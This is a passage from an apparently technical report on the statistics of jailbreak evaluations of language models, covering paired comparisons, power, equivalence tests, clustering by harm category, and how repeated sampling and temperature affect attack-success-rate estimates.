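These figures are well above one half, but they are correlations between average rates over many responses. The correlation between single responses is lower because each response adds its own randomness. If half the variance of a single outcome comes from the prompts, as in Wang's model, correlations of 0.78 to 0.81 fall to about 0.4. The true standard error would then be about 10% larger than the rule gives.

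Results probably correlate less between two companies' chatbots than between these models, which share their safety data and size. The prompt set also combined strong and weak attack templates, which raises the correlation because the strong ones work better on any model. When Chang and colleagues statistically removed the effects of the template and the request on a subset of the prompts, the gap in correlation between models from the same pretraining run and models from separate runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53. The correlation between separate runs therefore cannot have been much above one half after this adjustment. In a study with a single attack, there are no differences between templates to raise the correlation.

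However, the rule's error is limited, because the true standard error is at most the unpaired one as long as the two models' outcomes are not negatively correlated. For models with similar rates, the unpaired standard error is 1.41 times the rule's figure. When the rates are far apart and A has the higher one, the rule is nearly right whatever the overlap. For example, with rates of 10% and 1%, the true standard error is within about 5% of A's own.

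When a published comparison doesn't include per-prompt results, the rule is a reasonable first check, and the unpaired standard error provides a cautious one. If the two checks disagree, the totals aren't enough to determine whether the models differ. At rates of a few percent on 100 prompts, the counts are too small for any rule based on standard errors, so the test has to use the discordant counts.

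### How large a difference a study can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 100 prompts, rates near 50% and an unpaired test, the standard error of the difference is 7.1 points, so an observed gap must be at least about 14 points to be significant. If the true gap were 14 points, the observed gap would fall below that about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.80 standard errors, or about 20 points.

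The table gives this smallest detectable difference, in percentage points, for set sizes used in jailbreak studies. Each rate is the average of the two models' ASRs. The paired columns assume a correlation of 0.5, as in Wang's rule.

| Prompts | Near 10%, unpaired | Near 10%, paired | Near 50%, unpaired | Near 50%, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.8 | 11.9 | 28.0 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 19.8 | 14.0 |
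| 159 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 15.7 | 11.1 |
| 313 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 520 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Multiplying an entry by 0.7 gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant. The entries for 50 prompts and success rates near 10% are rough, because the normal approximation is poor with so few successes. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results halves the number of prompts a study needs, so 50 prompts with pairing give the same precision as 100 without it.

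*Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often AI agents that operate a computer leak private information, reports detectable differences of 17.2 percentage points with 50 cases and 11.7 with 117 for an unpaired test. These are close to what the formula gives for rates near 10%.

In a paired design, the detectable difference depends on how many prompts are discordant. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle authorization, runs 45 scenarios under each condition and compares conditions with the McNemar test. It could detect a difference of about 18.5 points if 10 scenarios were discordant, but the difference would have to be 42.4 points if all 45 were. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares different images attached to the same 313 prompts and reports detectable differences of 6 to 10 points, depending on the model under attack. With a correlation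 of one half, the detectable difference would be at most 7.9 points, whatever the attack success rate. The 10-point figure is larger, so pairing must have helped less in that case than the rule of thumb assumes, although the study compared images, not models.

Small absolute differences can matter a great deal when attacks rarely succeed. Cutting an ASR from 1% to 0.5%, for example, halves it. With 520 prompts, as in AdvBench, even a one-sided unpaired test, which checks only for improvement, would detect this change only about 24% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Pairing could reduce that number to about a third at best, if every prompt that still succeeded against the new model had also succeeded against the old one. At even lower rates, a test with no successes is still weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*,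 calculates that such a result on 520 prompts is about three quarters as likely at a true rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%.

Miller's advice that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions comes from the same kind of calculation. He calculates that detecting a three-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, but he mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference. His assumptions, that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of one half, imply a variance of 1/12, which gives about 730 questions. His example also assumes that the evaluator can measure each question's score without randomness in the response. With one success or failure per prompt, rates near 50% and the same correlation, detecting a three-point difference takes about 2,200 prompts, more than four times as many as AdvBench has.

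Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose two models have attack success rates near 50% with a true gap of five points, and many laboratories each compare them with an unpaired test on 100 prompts. About one in nine would find a significant difference. Each of those would report a gap of at least 14 points, nearly three times the true one, because a smaller gap would not be significant with that many prompts. If only significant comparisons are published, the literature will contain large differences in robustness that later studies fail to reproduce.

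Power should be calculated before the study. Some papers calculate it afterwards from the observed difference, as *Capable but Careless* does for its main comparisons. For a given test, power calculated this way only restates the p-value, so a non-significant result will always appear to have had low power. *Capable but Careless* also reports detectable differences, which are more informative because they depend on the design and not on the result.

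### Showing that two models are equally robust

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 prompts against each of two models, A and B, with 8 prompts succeeding only against A and 8 only against B. The McNemar p-value is 1, the highest possible. But the standard error of the difference is 4 points and the 95% interval runs from about −8 to 8, so either model could be several points more robust than the other.

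*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same caution to compressed models, smaller versions that developers often describe as nearly as good as the originals. The paper states in advance that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence" and uses an equivalence test instead.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual test of equivalence, which consists of two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. One test checks whether the data rule out A's ASR exceeding B's by the margin or more, and the other checks the reverse. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the models are equivalent within the margin. The same conclusion follows if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is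 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test puts its whole 5% in one tail.

For the two models with 20 successes each, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −6.6 to 6.6 points. This establishes equivalence within a margin of seven points, but not within five or three. With these rates and a similar overlap, a study would need about 1,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within three points, even if the models were equally robust. None of the standard harmful-behavior sets is that large.

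A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests whether models' safety scores change when the models run inside scaffolds, software that organizes their work into steps or divides it among several copies. The margin was two points, which the authors considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. The ReAct scaffold changed the scores significantly (p = 0.017), but the whole 90% interval for the change was within the margin. Only 4 of 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks showed equivalence.

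Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before seeing the data, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to contain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) computes its margins from the results and claims only that they rule out effects larger than a certain size, not that they establish equivalence. Where the margin is very wide, it reports the result as inconclusive. A jailbreak study without a preset margin can make the same limited claim. For the two models above, it could report that the data rule out a difference of more than 6.6 points.

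A margin that is sensible at one ASR may be too wide at a lower one. A difference of three percentage points is modest between ASRs of 50% and 53%, but between 1% and 4% it means the attack succeeds four times as often against one model as against the other. For models with very low ASRs, the researcher could set the margin as a ratio, such as requiring that neither ASR be more than twice the other, though this takes far more prompts.

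Developers often need only one of the two one-sided tests that make up the equivalence test. A company replacing an old model may want to show that the new one is not less robust by more than the margin, and it has no reason to rule out an improvement. If A is the old model and B the new one, the split of 12 and 2 easily passes this test with a three-point margin. The split of 8 and 8 does not pass, because the new model's ASR could still be 6.6 points higher than the old model's.

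## Correlated outcomes within harm categories and among similar prompts

The tests and intervals described so far treat the outcomes on different prompts as independent. But in most harmful-behavior sets, the prompts come in groups, or clusters, such as ten requests about malware or several rewordings of one question. An attack that succeeds on one prompt in a cluster is more likely to succeed on the others. A hundred prompts in a few clusters can therefore provide much less information about a model than a hundred unrelated prompts.

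### How outcomes come to agree

Outcomes within a harm category may agree because safety training covered some kinds of harm more thoroughly than others. The judge can also make them agree. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and varied only the wording of its instructions. Results for copyright prompts differed by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, while results for harassment did not change. A lenient instruction about copyright can therefore shift the results for the whole category, even if the tested model's responses stay the same.

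Outcomes tend to agree most among near-duplicate requests. AdvBench's 520 prompts include 24 about bomb-making. If an attack either succeeds on all 24 or fails on all 24, and the other 496 prompts are independent, the variance of the number of successes is proportional to 24² + 496 = 1,072 instead of 520. These 24 prompts, less than 5% of the set, roughly double the variance, so the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 250 independent ones.

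Some researchers avoid the problem by dropping near-duplicates, as in the 50-request AdvBench subset that Nguyen and colleagues used. But the outcomes of near-duplicates rarely match perfectly, so dropping them discards some information. It also changes the quantity being estimated, because it changes each topic's weight in the average. An analyst can instead keep every prompt, label its family, and account for correlation within families when computing the standard error.

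Prompts can also be similar without being copies. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity among the benchmark prompts was 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the measure, and their average similarity to the user queries was about 0.06. Similar wording is only indirect evidence of correlated outcomes, because two nearly identical prompts can differ in the one word that leads to a refusal.

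Clusters also arise when a study applies several attack templates to each request. Applying five templates to 100 requests gives 500 outcomes, but these are clustered by request, since a mild request may well succeed under all five templates. Outcomes are also clustered by template, which matters if the claim is about attacks in general.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, r, measures how strongly the outcomes in a cluster agree. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts picked at random from the same cluster, and it equals the share of the variance that lies between clusters:

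r = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

When r is 0, the grouping makes no difference, and when r is 1, the attack succeeds on either every prompt in a cluster or none of them. With an overall ASR of 30% and r = 0.2, the true rates of the categories have a standard deviation of about 20 points, so categories at 10% and 50% would not be unusual.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a rate. For clusters of m prompts each,

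design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. For ten categories of ten prompts and r = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 100 prompts give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The standard error of a 30% attack success rate rises from 4.6 to 7.7 percentage points. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when clusters are large. In one of Kaur's examples, clusters of 25 with r = 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

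Adding prompts to the same categories has limited benefit because a cluster's effective size never exceeds 1/r, however many prompts it contains. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes the same limit for repeated ratings of a single item. With r = 0.2, ten categories have a combined effective size of at most 50 independent prompts, even if they contain thousands.

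Miller measured the effect of clustering on three tests of ability, using Anthropic's models. The last column below is a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation, calculated from each ratio by assuming that all the clusters in a test are the same size.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
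| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

In the reading tests, several questions share a passage. MGSM includes each mathematics problem in ten languages, so it is the most similar of the three to a jailbreak study that inserts each request into ten templates.

Few comparable figures exist for safety tests. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found that none reported how strongly the outcomes depended on one another. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tested for clusters of similar prompts within single categories, using a statistic that is 0.5 for texts scattered at random and approaches 1 for tight clusters. It was between 0.61 and 0.66 for the three parts of HarmBench and between 0.73 and 0.88 for four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source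 testing tool, so both contain clusters of similar text. On the Garak sets, they estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The HarmBench figures do not measure how far the outcomes agree.

### Why the correlation of the differences matters

A paired comparison also removes category effects that the two models share. If both models' ASRs are 40 percentage points higher on malware prompts than on average, those 40 points cancel when one model's ASR is subtracted from the other's.

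*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, reports an intraclass correlation within prompts of 0.258. With an average of 20 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. This correction suits comparisons between different groups of prompts. According to the study, it would adjust in the wrong direction for comparisons between models that all answered the same prompts, because sharing prompts makes those comparisons more precise.

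The cancellation is incomplete if the gap between the models varies from one category to another. Miller's clustered standard error for paired differences allows for this. Write d for a prompt's difference a − b and d̄ for the average of d over all n prompts. Then

SE = (1/n) √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ over prompts in the cluster of (d − d̄) ]² )

The analyst subtracts the average difference from each prompt's difference, adds up the results within each cluster, squares those sums and adds the squares. If every cluster has one prompt, the formula reduces to the ordinary paired standard error. The standard error grows when the deviations within a cluster mostly have the same sign, because they add up instead of cancelling out.

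In the running example, 12 of the 100 prompts succeed only against A and 2 succeed only against B. Suppose the set has ten categories of ten prompts, with the 12 split evenly between two categories and the 2 split evenly between two others. The average difference in successes (A minus B) is 0.1 per prompt, or 1 per category.

| Categories | Net successes against A, per category | Minus the average | Squared |
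|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Two | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Six | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 2 × 25 + 2 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 64, so the standard error is √64/100, or 8.0 points. The ordinary paired standard error is 3.6 points. Clustering multiplies the variance of the difference by 4.9, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.44 for the differences.

The 18 prompts that succeed against both models do not affect this, because their difference is zero. If nine of them fell in each of two of the other six categories, the clustered standard errors of the two separate rates would be 12.0 and 11.1 points. Combining these as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 16.4 points for the difference, but the correct figure would still be 8.0.

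A correlation of 0.44 is probably high. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and compared each with a version trained only on correct advice. The models answered 30 questions about self-interested behavior, each phrased six ways and asked twice per phrasing. The design effects for the paired differences ranged from 0.9 to 3.0, which implies a correlation of at most about 0.2 among the 12 answers to a question. The design effect was smallest where the two versions behaved almost identically and largest where they were 43 points apart.

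Kaplan also found that changes can concentrate in a few categories. In a preliminary run over seven traits, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the scores for two traits fell by about 16 and 18 points. These comparisons are between versions of the same model, without jailbreaks. Differences between two companies' models may vary more across categories, since companies set different policies and train on different data.

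### Are the categories a sample or a complete list?

The evidence that B is more robust than A in the running example depends on what the ten categories stand for:

| Treatment of the categories | Standard error, points | 95% interval, points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, prompts independent | 3.6 | 2.4 to 17.3 | 0.013 |
| A sample from many possible categories | 8.4 | −9.1 to 29.1 | 0.27 |
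| The complete list of categories | 2.7 | 4.7 to 15.3 | 0.0002 |

The middle row treats the ten category averages as the data and applies an ordinary t-test with 9 degrees of freedom. Its standard error is slightly larger than 8.0 because it includes a correction for the small number of categories. If someone repeated the study with a new sample of ten categories, the sample might not include the two in which A did badly.

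The bottom row is for stratified sampling, in which every repetition uses the same ten categories with ten new prompts in each. Only variation within categories then adds uncertainty. The p-value of 0.0002 is too small, because the six categories without discordant prompts contribute zero variance, much as a model with no successes gets a normal interval of zero width. The exact McNemar test remains valid here as a test of whether the models are equally robust in every category, and its p-value is still 0.013.

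Economists have had the same argument about regional data. The usual advice was to cluster whenever outcomes within a group are correlated, and to use the largest groups available. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, a paper that reached the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023, reject both parts of it. In their view clustering is a matter of how the study was designed. The adjustment is justified in two situations:

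- The researchers sampled some clusters from a larger population, so there are clusters of interest that they never observed.
- The researchers assigned treatments to whole clusters instead of to individuals.

A jailbreak comparison that runs every prompt against both models does not meet the second condition, so everything depends on the first.

Abadie and colleagues used a simulation to show that clustering standard errors unnecessarily does harm. Their population had ten million people in 100 clusters, and a treatment raised the outcome by one unit in half of the clusters and lowered it by one unit in the other half. They drew a random 1% of the people, which included members of every cluster, and repeated this 10,000 times. The ordinary confidence intervals had the right coverage, but the clustered ones were far too wide, even though the treatment effect varied from cluster to cluster.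 The decision whether to cluster therefore "cannot be informed solely by the data".

There is a reasonable case for treating harm categories as a complete list. A company's usage policy names the kinds of request it prohibits, and a developer may want to know only about those. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes a prompt set as a sample of behaviors from a harm taxonomy, which means that the taxonomy is fixed and only the behaviors vary under this description.

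However, the published sets don't agree on a taxonomy. JBB-Behaviors has ten categories and StrongREJECT has six, and attackers are not limited to either list. A claim that B resists misuse better than A, without naming particular harms, also covers categories that the set leaves out. The sampled view suits such a claim better, although nobody drew the categories at random and the p-value of 0.27 is only approximate. The fixed view suits a narrower claim that names the list, such as "B is more robust on average across these ten categories".

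In an intermediate case, where the ten categories were drawn at random from a policy with twenty, the usual survey formula would give a standard error of 6.3 points and a p-value of about 0.14.

Families of prompts that reword a single request are nearly always a sample from a larger set, because hardly any claim about robustness concerns only the requests tested. An analyst who treats the harm categories as fixed should still cluster by family within each category.

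An analysis can adopt the fixed view implicitly. Llewellyn and colleagues, for example, group prompts by the similarity of their text, estimate one success rate for each group and report the plain average of those rates. Their interval reflects uncertainty about the rates of these particular groups but does not account for groups missing from the set, so it can be narrower than the ordinary interval. For one set of Garak attacks on Mamba-2.8B, a small open model, the ordinary interval was 22% to 40% and theirs was 24% to 28%.

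Averaging over groups also changes the rate itself, because a large group no longer counts for more than a small one. On the same attacks, the ordinary success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia-2.8B, another small open model. The new method gave 26% and 24%. With groups labeled by hand, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order of the two models. Researchers should therefore report how they weight categories and families as well as how they compute the standard error.

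The results by category are worth publishing whichever view an analyst takes. In the running example, they show that B's advantage comes entirely from two categories. Removing one of them reduces the gap from 10 points to 4.4, and removing both puts A ahead by 2.5 points.

### What to do with few categories

Miller's formula works well when there are hundreds of clusters, as in the reading tests, but with ten it relies on only ten numbers. If the same 14 discordant prompts were spread so that every category had one more success against A than against B, every sum in the formula would be zero. The standard error would then also be zero, although ten categories can hardly establish the gap with certainty.

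The formula also tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few clusters, because it measures each category's deviation from an average that includes that category. The usual cutoff of 1.96 makes false positives more likely still, because it is only right when the standard error is known precisely. With ten categories of equal size whose differences follow a normal distribution, a test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 10% of the time. With six categories, as in StrongREJECT, the rate would be about 13%.

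The simplest remedy is to multiply the standard error by √(G/(G − 1)), where G is the number of clusters, and to replace the normal distribution with a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. In the running example, the standard error rises from 8.0 to 8.4 points, the cutoff from 1.96 to 2.26 and the p-value from 0.21 to 0.27. The correction is exact only if the categories are equal in size and their differences are normally distributed, and the differences in the example (two of 6, two of −1 and six of 0) are plainly not normal.

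A permutation test avoids the normal assumption. If neither model has an advantage, each category's difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Four categories have a nonzero difference, which gives 16 combinations of signs. Eight of these produce a total gap of at least 10 prompts in either direction, so the p-value is 0.5. With only four such categories, the p-value could not be lower than 0.125, so this study could not have produced a significant result by this test.

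For a single model's ASR, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method based on the beta-binomial distribution. It assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution whose mean θ is the overall rate. A small d means that the clusters differ widely, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). The method draws and weights pairs of θ and d as in their paired method, which takes a fraction of a second on one processor.

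In simulations with clustered data, both the ordinary normal intervals and the clustered ones fell short of their stated coverage on small datasets. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore clusters, did no better. Only the clustered Bayesian method had the right coverage at every sample size, and its coverage stayed close to the stated level when the overall rate came from a different distribution than the prior or was fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%.

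However, the simulated clustering was severe, since the prior for d implies an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6, higher than any value implied by Miller's tests. Bowyer and colleagues also drew d from the Bayesian method's own prior, even in the runs with fixed success rates. The results are therefore strong evidence against the normal formulas when outcomes within clusters are highly correlated, but weaker evidence about how the Bayesian method performs when its assumption about the clustering is wrong.

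The beta-binomial model is also useful when no attack succeeds and Miller's formula fails. For 100 prompts in ten categories of ten with r = 0.2, it raises the one-sided upper 95% bound from 3.0% to 5.5%. Kaur warns against using the effective sample size of 36 in an exact interval instead, which would give a bound of about 8%, because the exact method requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect describes only the variance. The analyst still has to take r from earlier data, since a test without successes contains no information about it.

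Bowyer and colleagues do not extend the clustered method to differences between two models. A multilevel logistic regression can do this. It models the log-odds of success on each prompt as the sum of

- an overall effect of the model under attack,
- an effect of the category, shared by both models,
- an extra effect of the category on one model relative to the other,
- an effect of the individual prompt, also shared.

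A claim about categories in general requires the third term. *Who Gets Named* fitted a regression with a shared effect for each prompt. In a jailbreak comparison, a regression with only shared effects would assume that the gap between A and B is the same in every category on the log-odds scale, and its interval would be too narrow if the gap varies. Ten categories are too few to estimate that variation precisely, so with the third term included, the interval will be wide and will depend on the prior or the fitting method.

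Spreading the same number of prompts over more categories helps more than any of these corrections. In a paired comparison of models with rates near 50%, 100 independent prompts are enough to detect a difference of 14 points with 80% power. If the per-prompt differences between models have an intraclass correlation of 0.2 within categories, ten categories of ten prompts raise the smallest detectable difference to about 23 points, and the correction for few clusters raises it further. With fifty categories of two prompts, it is about 15 points.

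## Random variation in sampled responses

Collecting several responses to each prompt averages out the randomness in a chatbot's choice of words, but the result still depends on which prompts happen to be in the set.

### Prompt variance and response variance

Suppose that an attack has its own probability of success on each prompt, θ. An evaluator collects K responses to each of n prompts and averages all the results. The variance of the measured ASR is then

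Var(ASR) = (prompt variance + response variance / K) / n

- The prompt variance is the variance of θ from one prompt to the next.
- The response variance is the average of θ(1 − θ). A prompt adds most to it when the attack succeeds half the time, and nothing when the attack always or never succeeds.

Miller derives this split and notes that extra responses reduce only the response variance. With one response per prompt, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), the quantity used in the normal interval for a single rate. That interval, like Wilson's, therefore accounts for both sources of random variation. It is valid with one response per prompt, though wider than it would be with more responses per prompt.

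For a worked example, take a setting that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used in a simulation. It has 159 prompts, the number left in HarmBench's test set without the copyright and contextual requests, and θ follows a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution. The average ASR is 9.1%. The attack has less than a 1% chance on about 30% of the prompts and better than an even chance on fewer than 2%. The prompt variance is 0.0153 and the response variance is 0.0673, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

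| Responses per prompt | New prompts | Same prompts, new responses | All responses pooled as if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling ten responses per prompt roughly halves the standard error for new prompts, from 2.3 points to 1.2. Sampling more than ten reduces it only slightly further, because no number of responses can bring it below about 1.0.

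The last column contains a common mistake, which is to treat the 1,590 responses as independent trials. This gives a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.2. Ten responses to one prompt form a cluster, just as ten prompts in one harm category do. The intraclass correlation is the prompt variance divided by the total variance, which is 0.19 here, and the design effect is 2.7.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mistake in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 programming problems that 16 models each attempted five times under each of two sets of instructions. The pooled intervals were about half the correct width for claims about new problems and about twice the correct width for claims about those 99 problems alone. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

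*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for a model's accuracy on the fixed set of items and "generalized accuracy" for its accuracy on similar items.

An analyst can compute the correct standard error for new prompts without separating the variances, by taking the standard deviation of the share of successes on each prompt and dividing it by √n. Wilson's interval doesn't apply to these shares. When successes are rare, the beta-binomial method for clustered prompts, with each prompt as a cluster of K responses, is better than the normal formula.

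Separating the variances takes at least two responses per prompt. If s is the share of successes on a prompt, the estimates are

- response variance = average of s(1 − s) × K/(K − 1)
- prompt variance = variance of s across prompts − response variance / K

The subtraction in the second line is needed because the shares vary from prompt to prompt even if the true probabilities are all equal. Wang checked the equivalent correction for differences between two models, using five answers per question from a mathematics test. Without the correction, the estimate of the prompt variance was off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce the error, since it is the same on each question.

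### Which of the two is larger

For a Beta(α, β) distribution, the response variance is α + β times the prompt variance. In the worked example, this ratio is 4.4. Feng and colleagues also fitted Beta distributions to real data, with 10,000 attempts per prompt for each of 12 combinations of attack, tested model and judge. Their fits give ratios from 0.6 to 16.7, with a median of about 3.6. The response variance exceeded the prompt variance in 10 of the 12 combinations.

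These ratios probably overstate how much of the variation comes from the models, because each attempt also generated a new version of the attack text. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in only nine of the 12 cases. The tested models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, are not recent.

In Zhou and colleagues' coding data, most of the variance came from differences between prompts. The median ratio of response variance to prompt variance was 0.34, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed a typical model's interval by only 14%. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five. The models also ran at a low temperature, 0.3. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding). An evaluator can't assume the same ratio for another test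 or temperature, and should estimate it from a few repeated responses to each prompt.

### How often models change their response to a harmful request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation on requests without an attack. The October 2026 version uses 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt under 20 settings, which combined four temperatures with five seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator). A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

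A prompt flips if its responses do not all have the same label. The table gives the share of prompts that flipped:

| Model | All 20 settings | Temperature 0, five seeds | Temperature 1, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Part of the instability comes from having three labels. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts flipped. With only two labels, the figure was 17.8% if partial compliance counted as compliance and 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

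Flip rates are hard to compare across studies because they grow with the number of responses sampled per prompt. A prompt with a 5% chance of compliance would flip in 64% of batches of 20 responses but in only 23% of batches of five. The prompt contributes little to the response variance in either case.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single responses with the majority label, this time using a larger Llama model as the judge. A single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. With the temperature held fixed and five responses per prompt, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the single response is one of those used to determine the majority.

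Larsen concludes that tests with one response per prompt are insufficient for reliable safety assessment, and recommends at least three. That is sound advice for judging how a model handles a particular prompt, but an ASR should not be based on majority labels. A prompt on which the attack succeeds 40% of the time should add 0.4 to the count of successes, but a majority vote over many responses counts it as a failure. In the Beta example, majority voting would turn an ASR of 9.1% into one of about 1.6%. Averaging the responses avoids this bias. Counting a prompt as a success if any response succeeds measures ASR@K instead.

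The instability was concentrated in certain kinds of request. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models have clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The judge may also contribute, since rewording a judge's instructions changes verdicts most on copyright prompts. A set with many copyright prompts, such as the full HarmBench, may therefore have a much higher response variance than one without them.

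All four models are small, and Larsen did not test jailbreaks. An attack may well turn prompts that a model almost always refuses into prompts it refuses only sometimes, which would raise the response variance, but that can't be confirmed from this study.

### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical responses. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text under all five seeds for 73% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. The judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1, also caused some of the flips at temperature zero. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 prompts, and nine of those prompts still received mixed labels, so the judge alone caused at least nine of that model's 81 flips.

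Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced the variation in the text to rounding and batch size. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the sum. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from then on.

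Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the same question to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new calculations were slower, and in a separate trial they took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Some current models don't let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature setting without returning an error, and OpenRouter reports the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. An evaluator who requests temperature zero from these models may wrongly report greedy decoding.

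Miller's objection would hold even if greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable. On a true-or-false test where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the prompt variance is 1/12 and the response variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The response variance falls to zero, but the prompt variance triples to 1/4. With one answer per question, the standard error is unchanged, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by collecting more answers to each question.

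Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Response variance made up most of the variance in the difference between two models' scores at a temperature of 0.8, while prompt variance made up most of it at 0.2. The total variance was about the same at both temperatures.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between one third and 1, and the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. Rounding each success probability to 0 or 1 in the same way would lower the ASR of a fairly robust model, because most prompts have a success probability below one half. If greedy decoding always produced the more likely outcome, the ASR in the Beta example would fall from 9.1% to 1.6%, the same as under majority voting.

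Rounding each prompt's success rate to 0% or 100% could even reverse a comparison. Suppose an attack against model A works 40% of the time on every prompt, while against model B it always works on 20% of prompts and never on the rest. Under ordinary sampling, the ASRs are 40% for A and 20% for B. With rounding, they are 0% and 20%.

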